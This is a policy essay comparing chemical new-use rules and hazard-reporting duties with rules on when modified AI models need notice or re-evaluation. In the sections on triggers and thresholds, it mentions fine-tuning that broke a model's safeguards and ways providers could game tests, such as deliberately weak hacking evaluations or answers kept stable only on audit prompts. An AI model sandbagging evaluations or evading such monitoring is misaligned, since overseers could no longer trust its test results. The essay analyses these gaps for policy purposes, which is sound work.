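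If the EPA misses its deadline, it generally has to refund the fee, but the company still cannot start until the agency decides. The EPA negotiates most of its orders with the company. These orders typically require protective equipment, limit releases to air or water, or require further tests once production reaches a certain volume.

After EPA clears a use for one company, other companies must still file their own notices for the same use until the agency amends the rule, according to EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA*. The October 2025 proposal included such amendments for uses that EPA had reviewed and no longer wanted to be notified about. It would also tighten one SNUR by adding several uses, including any use in consumer products and any release that would raise the chemical's concentration in surface water above 11 parts per billion.

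### Three firms and a cut-off date

Suppose that on 1 March 2024 the EPA proposes a SNUR covering a solvent's use in metal degreasing, glues and household sprays. The final rule takes effect on 1 December 2024.

Firm A has used the solvent to degrease metal since 2019. It tells the EPA this during the comment period, and the agency takes degreasing out of the rule. Firm A can continue, and its competitors can start degreasing with the solvent too, because the exclusion applies to the use rather than to Firm A.

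Firm B starts making a glue with the solvent in July 2024, four months after the cut-off. It can continue through November but has to stop on 1 December. To resume, it must file a notice and leave its production line idle during the review.

Firm C wants to make a household spray but has not begun. If it files on 1 December 2024, the initial 90-day review ends on 1 March 2025, and a full extension would move that date to 30 May. Firm C could start sooner if the EPA quickly found the spray unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency had not decided by June, Firm C would have to keep waiting.

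The outcome is less clear if Firm A says nothing, perhaps because it does not know its process involves the chemical. The EPA used to argue that it could treat such a use as new.

### Extending one company's order to everyone

When the EPA reviews a new chemical and imposes conditions, its order binds only the company that submitted the notice, so a competitor could later make the same chemical without those precautions. EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains that the agency therefore usually follows an order with a significant new use rule (SNUR), which lists any departure from the order's conditions as a significant new use. Within 90 days of issuing an order, the EPA must consider whether to do this, and it must publish its reasons if it decides not to.

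In April 2026 the agency proposed two such rules for battery materials containing cobalt, lithium, manganese and nickel. It had received a dozen notices for these materials and was concerned that they could cause cancer, harm to reproduction, and allergic reactions of the skin and lungs. The Federal Register's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-2)* sets unusually detailed limits. Companies may use the materials only to make batteries. They must capture and control at least 99 percent of the dust and release none of the material into water. The average concentration in air at the edge of a site may not exceed 0.00013 milligrams per cubic metre over 14 days.

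Until a company has measured its workers' exposure, anyone who might inhale the material must wear a respirator with a protection factor of at least 1,000. After that, the requirement depends on the average concentration over eight hours. Workers need no respirator below 0.00053 milligrams per cubic metre, and work must stop above 5.3 milligrams per cubic metre.

Under the proposal, a factory whose dust controls were only 95 percent effective would have begun a significant new use, even if it made the same material for the same batteries. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "use", but it makes a notice rule work almost like a common safety standard. A company can either follow the conditions without filing a notice or ask the EPA to review a different way of working.

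### Postponing the analysis

A SNUR also lets the EPA postpone analysis that may never be needed. The Government of Canada's *United States significant new use rules and Canada significant new activity provisions*, a 2018 guide the two countries produced together, describes this as a long-standing practice. The EPA concentrates on the uses a company says it intends for a new chemical, lists other uses that might cause concern, and analyses those in detail only if somebody wants to begin one.

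Advance notice saves the EPA from studying every possible use of every chemical. But somebody may begin a listed use without realising that a rule applies, and the detailed analysis may then come too late or not at all.

SNURs can also stop companies from reviving a use that others have given up. In 2014 the EPA identified health risks from several uses of trichloroethylene, a solvent. One was a spray fixative that artists and picture framers used to give their work a water-repellent finish. The following year, the only US manufacturer of the spray agreed to reformulate it without trichloroethylene.

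That agreement did not prevent another company from entering the market, so in 2016 the EPA issued a SNUR covering trichloroethylene in consumer products. The rule had to exclude ongoing consumer uses, including pepper spray, lubricants and polish for horses' hooves. It therefore applied to any return of the fixative, but the EPA needed a different power to restrict the products still on sale.

### Why companies file so few notices

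Companies sent the EPA 9 significant new use notices in fiscal year 2022, 23 in 2023 and 7 in 2024, an average of 13 a year. The agency expects about 271 notices a year for new chemicals.

The number of SNURs in force is harder to establish. In the April 2026 proposal, the EPA refers to rules covering "over 1,000 chemicals". The 2018 guide gives a figure of more than 2,800 chemicals in an EPA database, but that includes proposed rules. An average of 13 notices a year is about one for every 77 chemicals using the lower figure, or one for every 215 using the higher.

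The cost of filing a notice may discourage some companies. The fee is $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business. The EPA estimates that the total cost, including preparation, is about $45,500 for a large company and $15,000 for a small one. For a large manufacturer, the delay and the possibility of a restrictive order probably matter more than the fee. Some companies will choose another chemical instead, which is good if the new use would have caused harm but bad if the substitute is worse.

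In other cases, nobody may want the use. The EPA writes SNURs for chemicals that companies no longer make and for uses that nobody has yet proposed. Many other SNURs repeat the conditions of an order, so a company that provides the required respirators and controls its dust has no reason to file. For these rules, few notices could be a sign of success.

It could also mean that companies are breaking the rules, knowingly or not. In some SNURs, the EPA withholds the chemical's exact name, or even the listed use, as confidential business information. A company must then show that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical before the EPA will tell it whether the rule applies. Sellers generally must ensure that their customers know about a SNUR, but a processor is exempt if it knows neither the chemical's exact identity nor that a SNUR covers it.

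The number of notices cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes. To find out, the EPA could inspect a sample of companies that handle chemicals under SNURs but have never filed a notice.

### Inhance and the forty-year-old use

Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, has treated plastic containers with fluorine by the same process since 1983. The treatment forms a barrier that keeps the contents from leaking out and other substances from getting in. It also produces PFAS, including PFOA, one of the most dangerous.

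The EPA proposed a SNUR for a group of long-chain PFAS in January 2015 and completed it in July 2020. Both versions named industries that the rule might affect, such as carpet mills and petroleum refineries, but neither mentioned companies that fluorinate plastic. Inhance did not report its process as an ongoing use.

The problem emerged in 2020, when Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, arranged tests that found high levels of PFAS in the pesticide Anvil 10+10 (DiFrisco, 2023). The EPA traced the contamination to containers that Inhance had fluorinated.

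In March 2022 the agency told Inhance that it was violating the SNUR and should either change its process or temporarily stop any fluorination that produced PFAS. Inhance did neither. In December 2022 it filed significant new use notices but maintained that the rule did not apply to it. The US government sued it the same month.

The EPA took about a year to decide on the notices. On 1 December 2023 it determined that three of the PFAS, including PFOA, presented an unreasonable risk and that six others might. It ordered Inhance to stop producing all nine. Holland & Knight (2024) report that the company had until 28 February 2024 to revise its process or cease operations. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it and challenged them in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which suspended them while it considered the case.

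#### What counts as new

The parties disputed the meaning of "new", which TSCA does not define. The EPA argued that a use was new if the agency had not previously known about it. Inhance replied that a process it had run for decades could not be new.

In March 2024 the court sided with Inhance and cancelled the orders. Judge Wilson (2024), in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, pointed out that section 5 requires notice before a use begins. The factors the EPA must consider also concern the future, including "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods. Congress had provided section 6 of TSCA for uses already under way, and that section requires the agency to weigh the economic consequences of a restriction. If the EPA could call any use it discovered "new", it could avoid that step.

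Wilson also thought the EPA's reading was unfair. By his account, neither Inhance nor the agency knew until March 2022 that the process created PFAS, so the company had no reason to speak up while the EPA was writing the rule.

The fairness argument is strong, because nobody can give 90 days' notice of something they began in 1983. But the ruling also weakens companies' incentive to investigate their own processes, because under the EPA's reading, a company that overlooked an ongoing use could lose the right to continue it. *What's New?*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that represented Inhance, agrees that industry used to bear much of the burden of making sure the agency learned about ongoing uses, and that the decision shifts this burden in at least some cases. The ruling binds lower federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so courts elsewhere could still adopt the EPA's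 reading.

A new-use rule cannot cover a danger discovered in a use already under way, and a win for the EPA would have solved only part of that problem. The agency accepted that it could not list ongoing uses it knew about. If Inhance had reported its process in 2015, the EPA would have had to leave it out of the SNUR, and a later discovery that the containers were dangerous would not have made the use new.

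#### After the ruling

In April 2024, environmental groups petitioned the EPA under section 6 for a rule against three PFAS that form during fluorination, and the agency granted the petition on 10 July. Earthjustice's *EPA Grants Petition to Regulate PFAS Found in Plastic Containers* presents this as a way around the court's decision, since section 6 covers existing uses. But granting a petition only commits the EPA to start work on a rule.

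Two weeks later, PEER and the Center for Environmental Health sued to make the agency act faster on PFOA. A district court dismissed the case, finding that the EPA had met any duty to act by publishing a request for comment. According to ELR's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026), an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 1 May 2026 for a different reason, holding that the groups had not established standing, the right to bring the case.

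Meanwhile, the EPA's website said that companies had phased out the manufacture of PFOA in the United States. Bergeson & Campbell's *PEER Files IQA Request to Correct EPA Claim* reports that PEER formally asked for a correction in October 2025. The EPA changed its wording a year later. SEJ's *EPA Quietly Backtracks On Claims US Has Phased Out Toxic Pfas Compounds* (2026), which excerpts a Guardian report, says Inhance was still treating up to 200 million containers a year. The company denies that measurable amounts of PFOA leach out and describes any PFOA present as an impurity.

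By then, more than four years had passed since the EPA accused Inhance of breaking the rule, and more than two since it had agreed to use section 6. Under a SNUR, delay burdens a company that wants to begin a use, but if the use is already under way, the company can continue during the delay while the public bears the risk.

### Canada's version

Canada has a similar tool under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999. A "significant new activity" is one that could put more of a substance into the environment, or expose the environment to it in a different way. The government can apply the significant new activity provisions to a substance it has assessed if it suspects that new activities could create new or greater risks.

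Canadian rules often use a quantity to mark where a new activity begins. A company that will handle more than 100 kilograms of isolated quinoline in a calendar year, for instance, must notify the government 180 days before it exceeds that amount. Officials then have 180 days to assess the information. A company can apply a quantity threshold more easily than a phrase such as "use in a consumer product", which it may have to interpret.

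Each Canadian rule also specifies what information a notice must contain. In the United States, companies generally submit only what they already have or can reasonably find out. But a Canadian company may begin once the assessment period ends, unless the government has imposed controls, while a US company must wait for the government's decision.

For new substances, Canada normally brings the rule into force as soon as it is published, with no formal comment period. For existing substances, it first publishes a draft and allows 60 days for comments, which gives companies a chance to report what they are already doing.

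The Canadian provisions would probably not have dealt with a case like Inhance any better. They exempt impurities and incidental reaction products, and PFAS that form by accident during fluorination could count as one or the other. They also do not cover workplace protection, which takes up much of the US rule on battery materials. But they can cover substances in food, drugs and cosmetics, which TSCA leaves to other laws.

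### A new-use rule for AI models

A regulator could apply the same approach to decisions that AI companies plan in advance. It might list opening a restricted model to the public, connecting a model to laboratory equipment, or publishing the parameters of a model that has so far run only on the company's own computers. Each has a clear starting point, and an identifiable company can give notice and wait before going ahead. Each also increases exposure or changes its form, two of the four factors that TSCA requires the EPA to consider.

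Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to vetted partners because of its cyber abilities, would have been a good candidate for a new-use rule. The rule would have required Anthropic to notify a regulator before offering the model to everyone. The regulator could have postponed a detailed study of public access until the company wanted to offer it, as the EPA does with new uses of chemicals.

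As the battery rule suggests, a regulator could list running a model without particular safeguards, such as checks on who is using it, as a new use. A restriction that one developer had negotiated would then also apply to its competitors. However, the regulator would have to decide which AI models were similar enough for the rule to cover, whereas companies making a battery material all make the same substance.

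A 90-day wait would be a big change for developers. OpenAI took less than a month to move GPT-5.6 Sol from selected partners to paid plans. The wait could be worthwhile for a few decisions that greatly increase exposure, but developers would have a strong reason to define their plans to fall outside the list.

Advance notice is much less useful for regulating what customers do with a hosted model. Customers found the WordPress flaw and the first PHP flaw within a month of the GPT-5.6 system card, long before a 90-day notice period would have ended. A regulator also could not review every unfamiliar task that millions of people give a model. The EPA receives about 13 significant new use notices a year and took a year to review Inhance's.

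The cut-off date would cause further problems. The EPA can ask chemical companies whether a use is ongoing, and it still missed Inhance. A provider of a hosted model would have to work out from its records what customers were already doing, and it might not be able to tell a student's biology question from the early stages of building a weapon. Within days of release, customers may have begun most of the uses a regulator would want to list, and a regulator that followed the EPA's rule on ongoing uses could no longer list them.

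The list would therefore have to apply from the day a model entered the market, or earlier. This is possible with new chemicals because the EPA reviews them before sale and Canada can bring its rules into force on publication. The PFAS rule took five and a half years from proposal to completion, and an AI model would probably be obsolete by then. A regulator could avoid writing a rule for each model by listing uses for a class of models in advance.

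Timing matters most for open-weight models. The developer can give notice and wait before releasing the model, but after release, anyone who has downloaded it can begin a listed use without the developer or the regulator knowing.

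## Deciding which changes to a model count as significant

A rule that requires notice of significant changes must distinguish them from trivial ones. Chemical regulators can often use physical criteria, which a company can check by laboratory test, inspection or weighing. For example, the EPA can specify a concentration in river water or work without a respirator, and Canada can specify a weight in kilograms.

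An AI rule could define a significant change by the amount of computation used to modify the model, which resembles the weight of a chemical. It could also use the model's score on a test of a dangerous capability, which is closer to toxicity. A third option is a change in exposure, such as opening the model to the public, connecting it to new tools or removing a safeguard. A fourth is the model's intended uses, as in pesticide law. Current AI rules use versions of most of these criteria, but they give a number only for computation.

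### The one-third line

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

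Suppose a developer trained a model with 3×10²⁵ operations. The threshold for modifiers is then 10²⁵, and a fine-tune of 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that. For some large language models, the number of training operations is roughly 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If the model has 300 billion parameters, the fine-tune still covers about 560 million tokens, or several thousand books. The modifier would need about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

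If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. This substitute threshold can be oddly low. For a model that took 9×10²⁴ operations, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the threshold is 3×10²⁴ if the modifier knows the original figure, but about 3.3×10²², or 90 times lower, if the modifier can neither find nor estimate it.

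The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes this explicit. If the developer in the example spent another 2×10²⁵ operations on its own model, the Commission would still treat it as the same model. The developer would have to keep updating its documentation and assessing systemic risk, but it would not have to start again as if the model were new.

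Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### For and against counting computation

A firm has to plan and pay for computation in advance, so it knows roughly how much it will use in time to give notice. It can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use, their top speed and the share of that speed it expects to achieve. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and a regulator could compare them with invoices. A threshold based on computation doesn't require anyone to agree on which dangers matter or design a test for them. Setting it as a share of the computation used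 in the original training also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same text takes more computation.

The main objection is that changes requiring little compute can have large effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break down the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which is under a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold of one third. Lowering the threshold would not help much. It would have to fall to about 0.003 percent to include the fine-tune of 10²¹ operations, and a great many harmless modifications would then count as significant too.

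A firm can connect a model to new tools, remove a filter or pay for longer reasoning without using any training computation. The counting rules also let a modifier exclude the computation used to generate synthetic training data if those data are publicly accessible, so it could lower its total by publishing the data. The guidelines set no rule for successive modifiers who each stay below the one-third threshold.

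The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" and expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present. It treats the threshold as an indicator, so a smaller modification could in principle make a firm a provider, although a firm far below the threshold has little reason to check. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms a provider's paperwork, but a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous.

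### Comparing what the two versions do

A regulator could instead measure the change in the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this.

The first way to measure how far a modified model is from the original is to rate both in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences. If the original rates 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the modified version rates 3, 3, 4 and 4, the distance is 2. A version that improved by half a level in all four domains would also be at a distance of 2.

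The second is to compare their answers to individual multiple-choice questions, since two versions can have the same score and still get different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the measure κ = (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is how often the versions agree and e is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If each question has four options and both versions answer 80 percent correctly, chance agreement is about 65 percent. If the versions agree on 90 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.71. Identical versions would score 1, and versions that agree no more often than chance would score 0.

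Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad ratings because general-purpose models are defined by their range. They acknowledge that this method would miss an improvement in only a few specific tasks. That is a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities. A fine-tune that taught a model to exploit one class of software flaw might hardly change its broad ratings but greatly change its answers on a test about such flaws.

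Either method requires testing both versions, which takes time and money. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore outline experiments to find out whether cheaper measures, such as computation or the amount of training data, predict the change in behaviour. They did not run the experiments or propose a threshold, and they regard setting one as a policy choice. They expect the relationship to depend on the method of fine-tuning, since some methods are much more efficient than others. Until someone runs the experiments, the one-third threshold rests on the Commission's expectations.

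### "Substantial modification" in the statutes

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system after it enters the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition has no numerical threshold. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

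*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, illustrates the definition of substantial modification with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether only lowering the cut-off score on the vendor's settings page would be one.

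The exemption for planned changes is attractive because a provider can describe its future updates once and then make them without a new assessment for each. But the provider has to know how much an update will change the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much fine-tuning will change a system, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

A planned update to one AI system can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. If the first vendor recalibrates its ratings under a plan it declared in advance, the alarms may work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm system or made a substantial modification to either product.

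The definition fits general-purpose systems badly, because they have no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment to compare with. A company that builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of a chat assistant has clearly given it a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether an employee in the personnel department does the same by asking the assistant to compare candidates' qualifications. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. An agent that chooses its own steps could also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should.

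California's SB 53 leaves more of this decision to the developer. It requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 also require reports on substantially modified models.

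SB 53 lets each large developer set its own test for a substantial modification, so two of them could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they do not have to write a framework that explains their test. Because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, they have a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promised a new report whenever a hacking score rose by five points would break the law if it forgot to publish one, but it would be much harder to catch if it had promised only to use its judgement.

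California cannot easily correct this by regulation. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise some of the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators removed that power. Each year the Department of Technology reviews the definitions that set the law's scope, but it can only recommend changes, as the National Law Review explains.

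### The Code's five grounds

The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of change. Providers that sign it give the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require a provider to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

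- A condition that the provider listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or more computation at the time of use.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
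- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, or have greatly improved the methods of evaluation.

The second ground includes tools and longer reasoning, which the one-third threshold does not cover. The last two grounds can apply even if the model has not changed. For example, if a provider had judged that its model could not produce a complete attack on widely used software, a discovery like Kues's WordPress exploit could require the provider to update the report.

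A provider that deliberately changes a model must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. On the other grounds, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this after it learns of the problem. Its most capable models also have a six-month schedule.

The Code does not require the provider to wait for permission. The provider normally sends the AI Office an updated report within five business days of completing it. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. Customers may therefore be using the changed model before the Office has seen the whole assessment.

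The Code also leaves the provider to decide what "materially" means, but it offers a way to be more precise. Between full assessments, providers must run quicker tests at trigger points they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training computation, user access, tools or computation at the time of use. For example, a provider could commit to repeating its hacking tests whenever it doubles the time a model may spend reasoning, a threshold an inspector could check.

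### Updates that nobody announces

All of these rules rely on providers to report their own changes, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a hosted model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how much companies disclose, defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience but that the provider does not publicly disclose. The provider might retrain the model, replace a safety filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or send some questions to a different model.

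Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on 29 questions, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary customer access. They asked, for instance, whether customers can choose a version that will not change, and whether a safety evaluation names the exact version tested. The providers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8), though Meta restricted access to its service during part of the study. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models against four further criteria, and six of the companies met three of them.

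Seven of the nine providers had published numerical safety results, and six had compared versions. But outsiders could not verify for any of the nine that the model customers were using was the one in the published evaluation. For example, customers can select dated versions of GPT-5, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced them.

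Anthropic came closest, because it named the fixed version it had tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, some of which had no safeguards. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Fewer than half the providers documented changes in how existing versions behaved, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

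Outside researchers could look for changes by testing the models repeatedly, but six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or might discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

They also found evidence that better identification is feasible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. An evaluator who records the code can later check whether the host still offers the same version.

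One person scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so another rater might reach somewhat different totals. The finding that nobody offers a verifiable match is more robust, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. Their study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often providers make silent updates or how many of these affect safety.

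### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence. They treat any numerical thresholds as illustrations.

A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if a change moved benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly altered how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or gave it a new dangerous capability. This trigger comes closest to measuring the hazard. But a provider could train the model to do well on the refusal tests, make little effort to bring out its hacking ability in tests, or divide a large improvement into steps that each stay below the threshold. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent providers from dividing up improvements this way.

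The rate of false alarms would depend on the number of tasks in the test. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of hacking tasks on average, and the trigger is a rise of five percentage points between two separate samples of 200 tasks. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about one time in eight. With 1,000 tasks in each sample, the rate would fall to about one in 200, but the tests would cost five times as much.

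A drift trigger would require updated documentation when a model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a threshold amount. Outsiders could run this check on a hosted model without the provider's help, if the provider's terms allowed it. This trigger would probably cause the most false alarms, because a change in tone or formatting can alter thousands of answers without making any of them more dangerous. It could also miss a fine-tune that changed only the answers to a few unusual requests. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might keep answers stable on the chosen prompts while behaviour drifted on others. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the provider has not seen.

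A component trigger would require a provider to log any change to parts such as filters, standing instructions, tools or the computation available for each answer. The trigger would not depend on test scores, so a provider could not avoid it by manipulating them. A provider could still leave a change out of the log, and a regulator would need access to internal records to find out. Providers may also adjust these parts so often that the important entries would be hard to find. A regulator could make them easier to spot by asking for quick disclosure only when a provider weakens a safeguard or adds a powerful tool.

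The triggers work less well for open-weight models because the regulator first has to learn that a modified version exists, and nobody keeps a central log of the filters and tools that each user adds or removes. Capability and drift are easier to measure than on a hosted model, though, since anyone can privately compare a modified version with the original. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work.

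None of the three would cover a discovery about an unchanged model, so a rule based on them would still need something like the Code's fifth ground.

### Choosing a line

The main candidates differ in who can apply them and whether the answer comes in time for advance notice.

| Line | Who can measure it | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used for the change | The modifier, from records of chips and time | Before the change | Small fine-tunes, new tools, weaker safeguards and longer reasoning |
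| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Anyone with the model, a good test and the skill to run it | After the change, but possibly before release | Untested abilities and weak or misleading test performance |
| Access, tools or safeguards | Whoever runs the model | Before the change | Improvements to the model behind the same access, and private changes to open-weight models |
| Intended use | Whoever builds or sells a product for a stated purpose | Before the product's launch | Uses that customers choose for themselves, including concealed misuse |

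When a model is hosted, changes to access, tools and safeguards are the most promising basis for advance notice, because the provider controls them and an inspector can check whether a filter is running or who has an account.

A rule based on chemical new-use rules would not cover a provider that made its model much better at hacking without changing who could use it. The provider would also have to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a newly trained version, even if the training took little computation. To keep the cost down, it could start with a short test and run the full set only if the score changed by more than chance would explain.

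## Duties to report newly found hazards

The EPA could not use its new-use rule against Inhance because the company had been fluorinating containers for decades. Another part of TSCA, Section 8(e), covers discoveries about existing products. It requires companies to tell the EPA when they learn that a chemical may be dangerous, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Congress was responding to manufacturers that had been slow to disclose what they knew, according to *Toxic Substances*, the EPA Alumni Association's history of the agency's work on chemicals. The history gives the example of vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics that caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

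AI law relies mainly on incident reports. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own laboratory, before anyone has misused it, may therefore have no duty to report it promptly, although a chemical company that found a hazard in the same way would have to.

### What chemical companies must report

Under Section 8(e), anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA "immediately" if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They don't have to report information they know the EPA already has. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days. Until 2003 the limit was 15 working days, according to the EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*. Companies must report emergency contamination by telephone as soon as they know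 about it.

"Reasonably supports" is a low standard. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. A company has to weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is to occur, and the more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure it takes to trigger the duty to report. For cancer and birth defects, a result in animals can be enough by itself.

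A company that tests a new solvent on rats and finds significantly more liver tumours in the dosed group should report the result within 30 days, even if an earlier study found none and the company has not sold any of the solvent. The EPA had found companies dismissing such results after weighing them against other evidence, and in the 1991 notice it told them to stop. Companies also may not offset a hazard against the chemical's economic benefits, or ignore a serious effect because the chemical is still in research and development.

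A single case of illness can also be reportable. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) lists any instance of cancer, birth defects, death or prolonged incapacitation that strongly implicates one or a few chemicals.

Companies do not have to search for information, but they are responsible for what a prudent person in their position would know. The EPA warns that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse for not knowing. A manager therefore cannot avoid responsibility by leaving a worrying report unread, but is not clearly required to commission a new study.

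Individuals can be liable as well as companies. Under EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, all employees and officers are personally responsible for reporting if their organisation has no internal procedure for it. If it has one, the liability stays with those who manage the reporting. This gives staff a reason to tell managers about hazards and the company a reason to set up a procedure.

### The pesticide versions

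Section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires a company with a registered pesticide to submit any additional factual information about unreasonable adverse effects. Industry groups argued that companies could decide for themselves which effects were unreasonable. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2020) recounts that a federal court rejected this argument in 1980. Companies must therefore submit the facts and let the agency judge them.

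The pesticide rules are more specific than section 8(e). They cover studies that show a new or more severe toxic effect, excess residues in food or water, and incidents involving people or animals. A company must also report when it ends a study early if the results would have been reportable, so it cannot avoid the duty by abandoning the test. It has 15 days to report an alleged human death, but it can report other serious incidents monthly and minor ones as quarterly totals.

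In the EU, Article 56 of Regulation 1107/2009 requires the holder of a pesticide authorisation to notify member states immediately of new information suggesting that the product no longer meets the conditions for approval. The holder must explain whether and how the product would fail those conditions. It must also record and report suspected harmful reactions in people, animals and the environment, and pass on relevant decisions by authorities outside the EU. The country that first authorised the product in each of the EU's regulatory zones evaluates the information.

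### What regulators do with the reports

Companies sent the EPA an average of 552 section 8(e) notices a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the agency's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. By mid-December 2025, the total since 1977 was 25,222. The 2022 to 2024 notices came from only about 35 companies a year. Most were large or medium-sized, because companies of that size can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reportable findings.

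Staff screen each notice to decide whether it needs a closer look or should go to another office. This screening is not a risk assessment and does not consider other data on the same chemical. The whole programme is estimated to take 3,963 hours a year, or about seven hours per notice. The EPA also credits the duty with changing what companies do, and many have told the agency that they revised labels, altered their manufacturing or stopped selling a product because of the findings they reported.

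Publication has been less reliable. The EPA posted 481 notices in its public database, ChemView, in 2017 and another 569 in 2018, then almost stopped. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 more by November 2021. Two EPA scientists said that staff had difficulty getting access to the notices, and one said the notices were going into a "black hole". The EPA replied that its staff did review them and blamed a lack of resources. It told Bloomberg Law that the employee who updated the website had retired and that the law did not require publication (*EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data*, 2021). The agency resumed posting on 25 January 2022, according to EPA (2022).

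Regulators can overlook even published notices. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont filed 16 notices about GenX, its replacement for the PFAS chemical PFOA. They described cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. When The Intercept wrote about the notices in 2016, the EPA seemed not to know of them, although they were in its database. In October 2021, the EPA published toxicity assessments that relied largely on those notices and found GenX very toxic. By then, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. DuPont had complied with the duty to report, but the EPA took about 15 years after the first notice to publish a full assessment.

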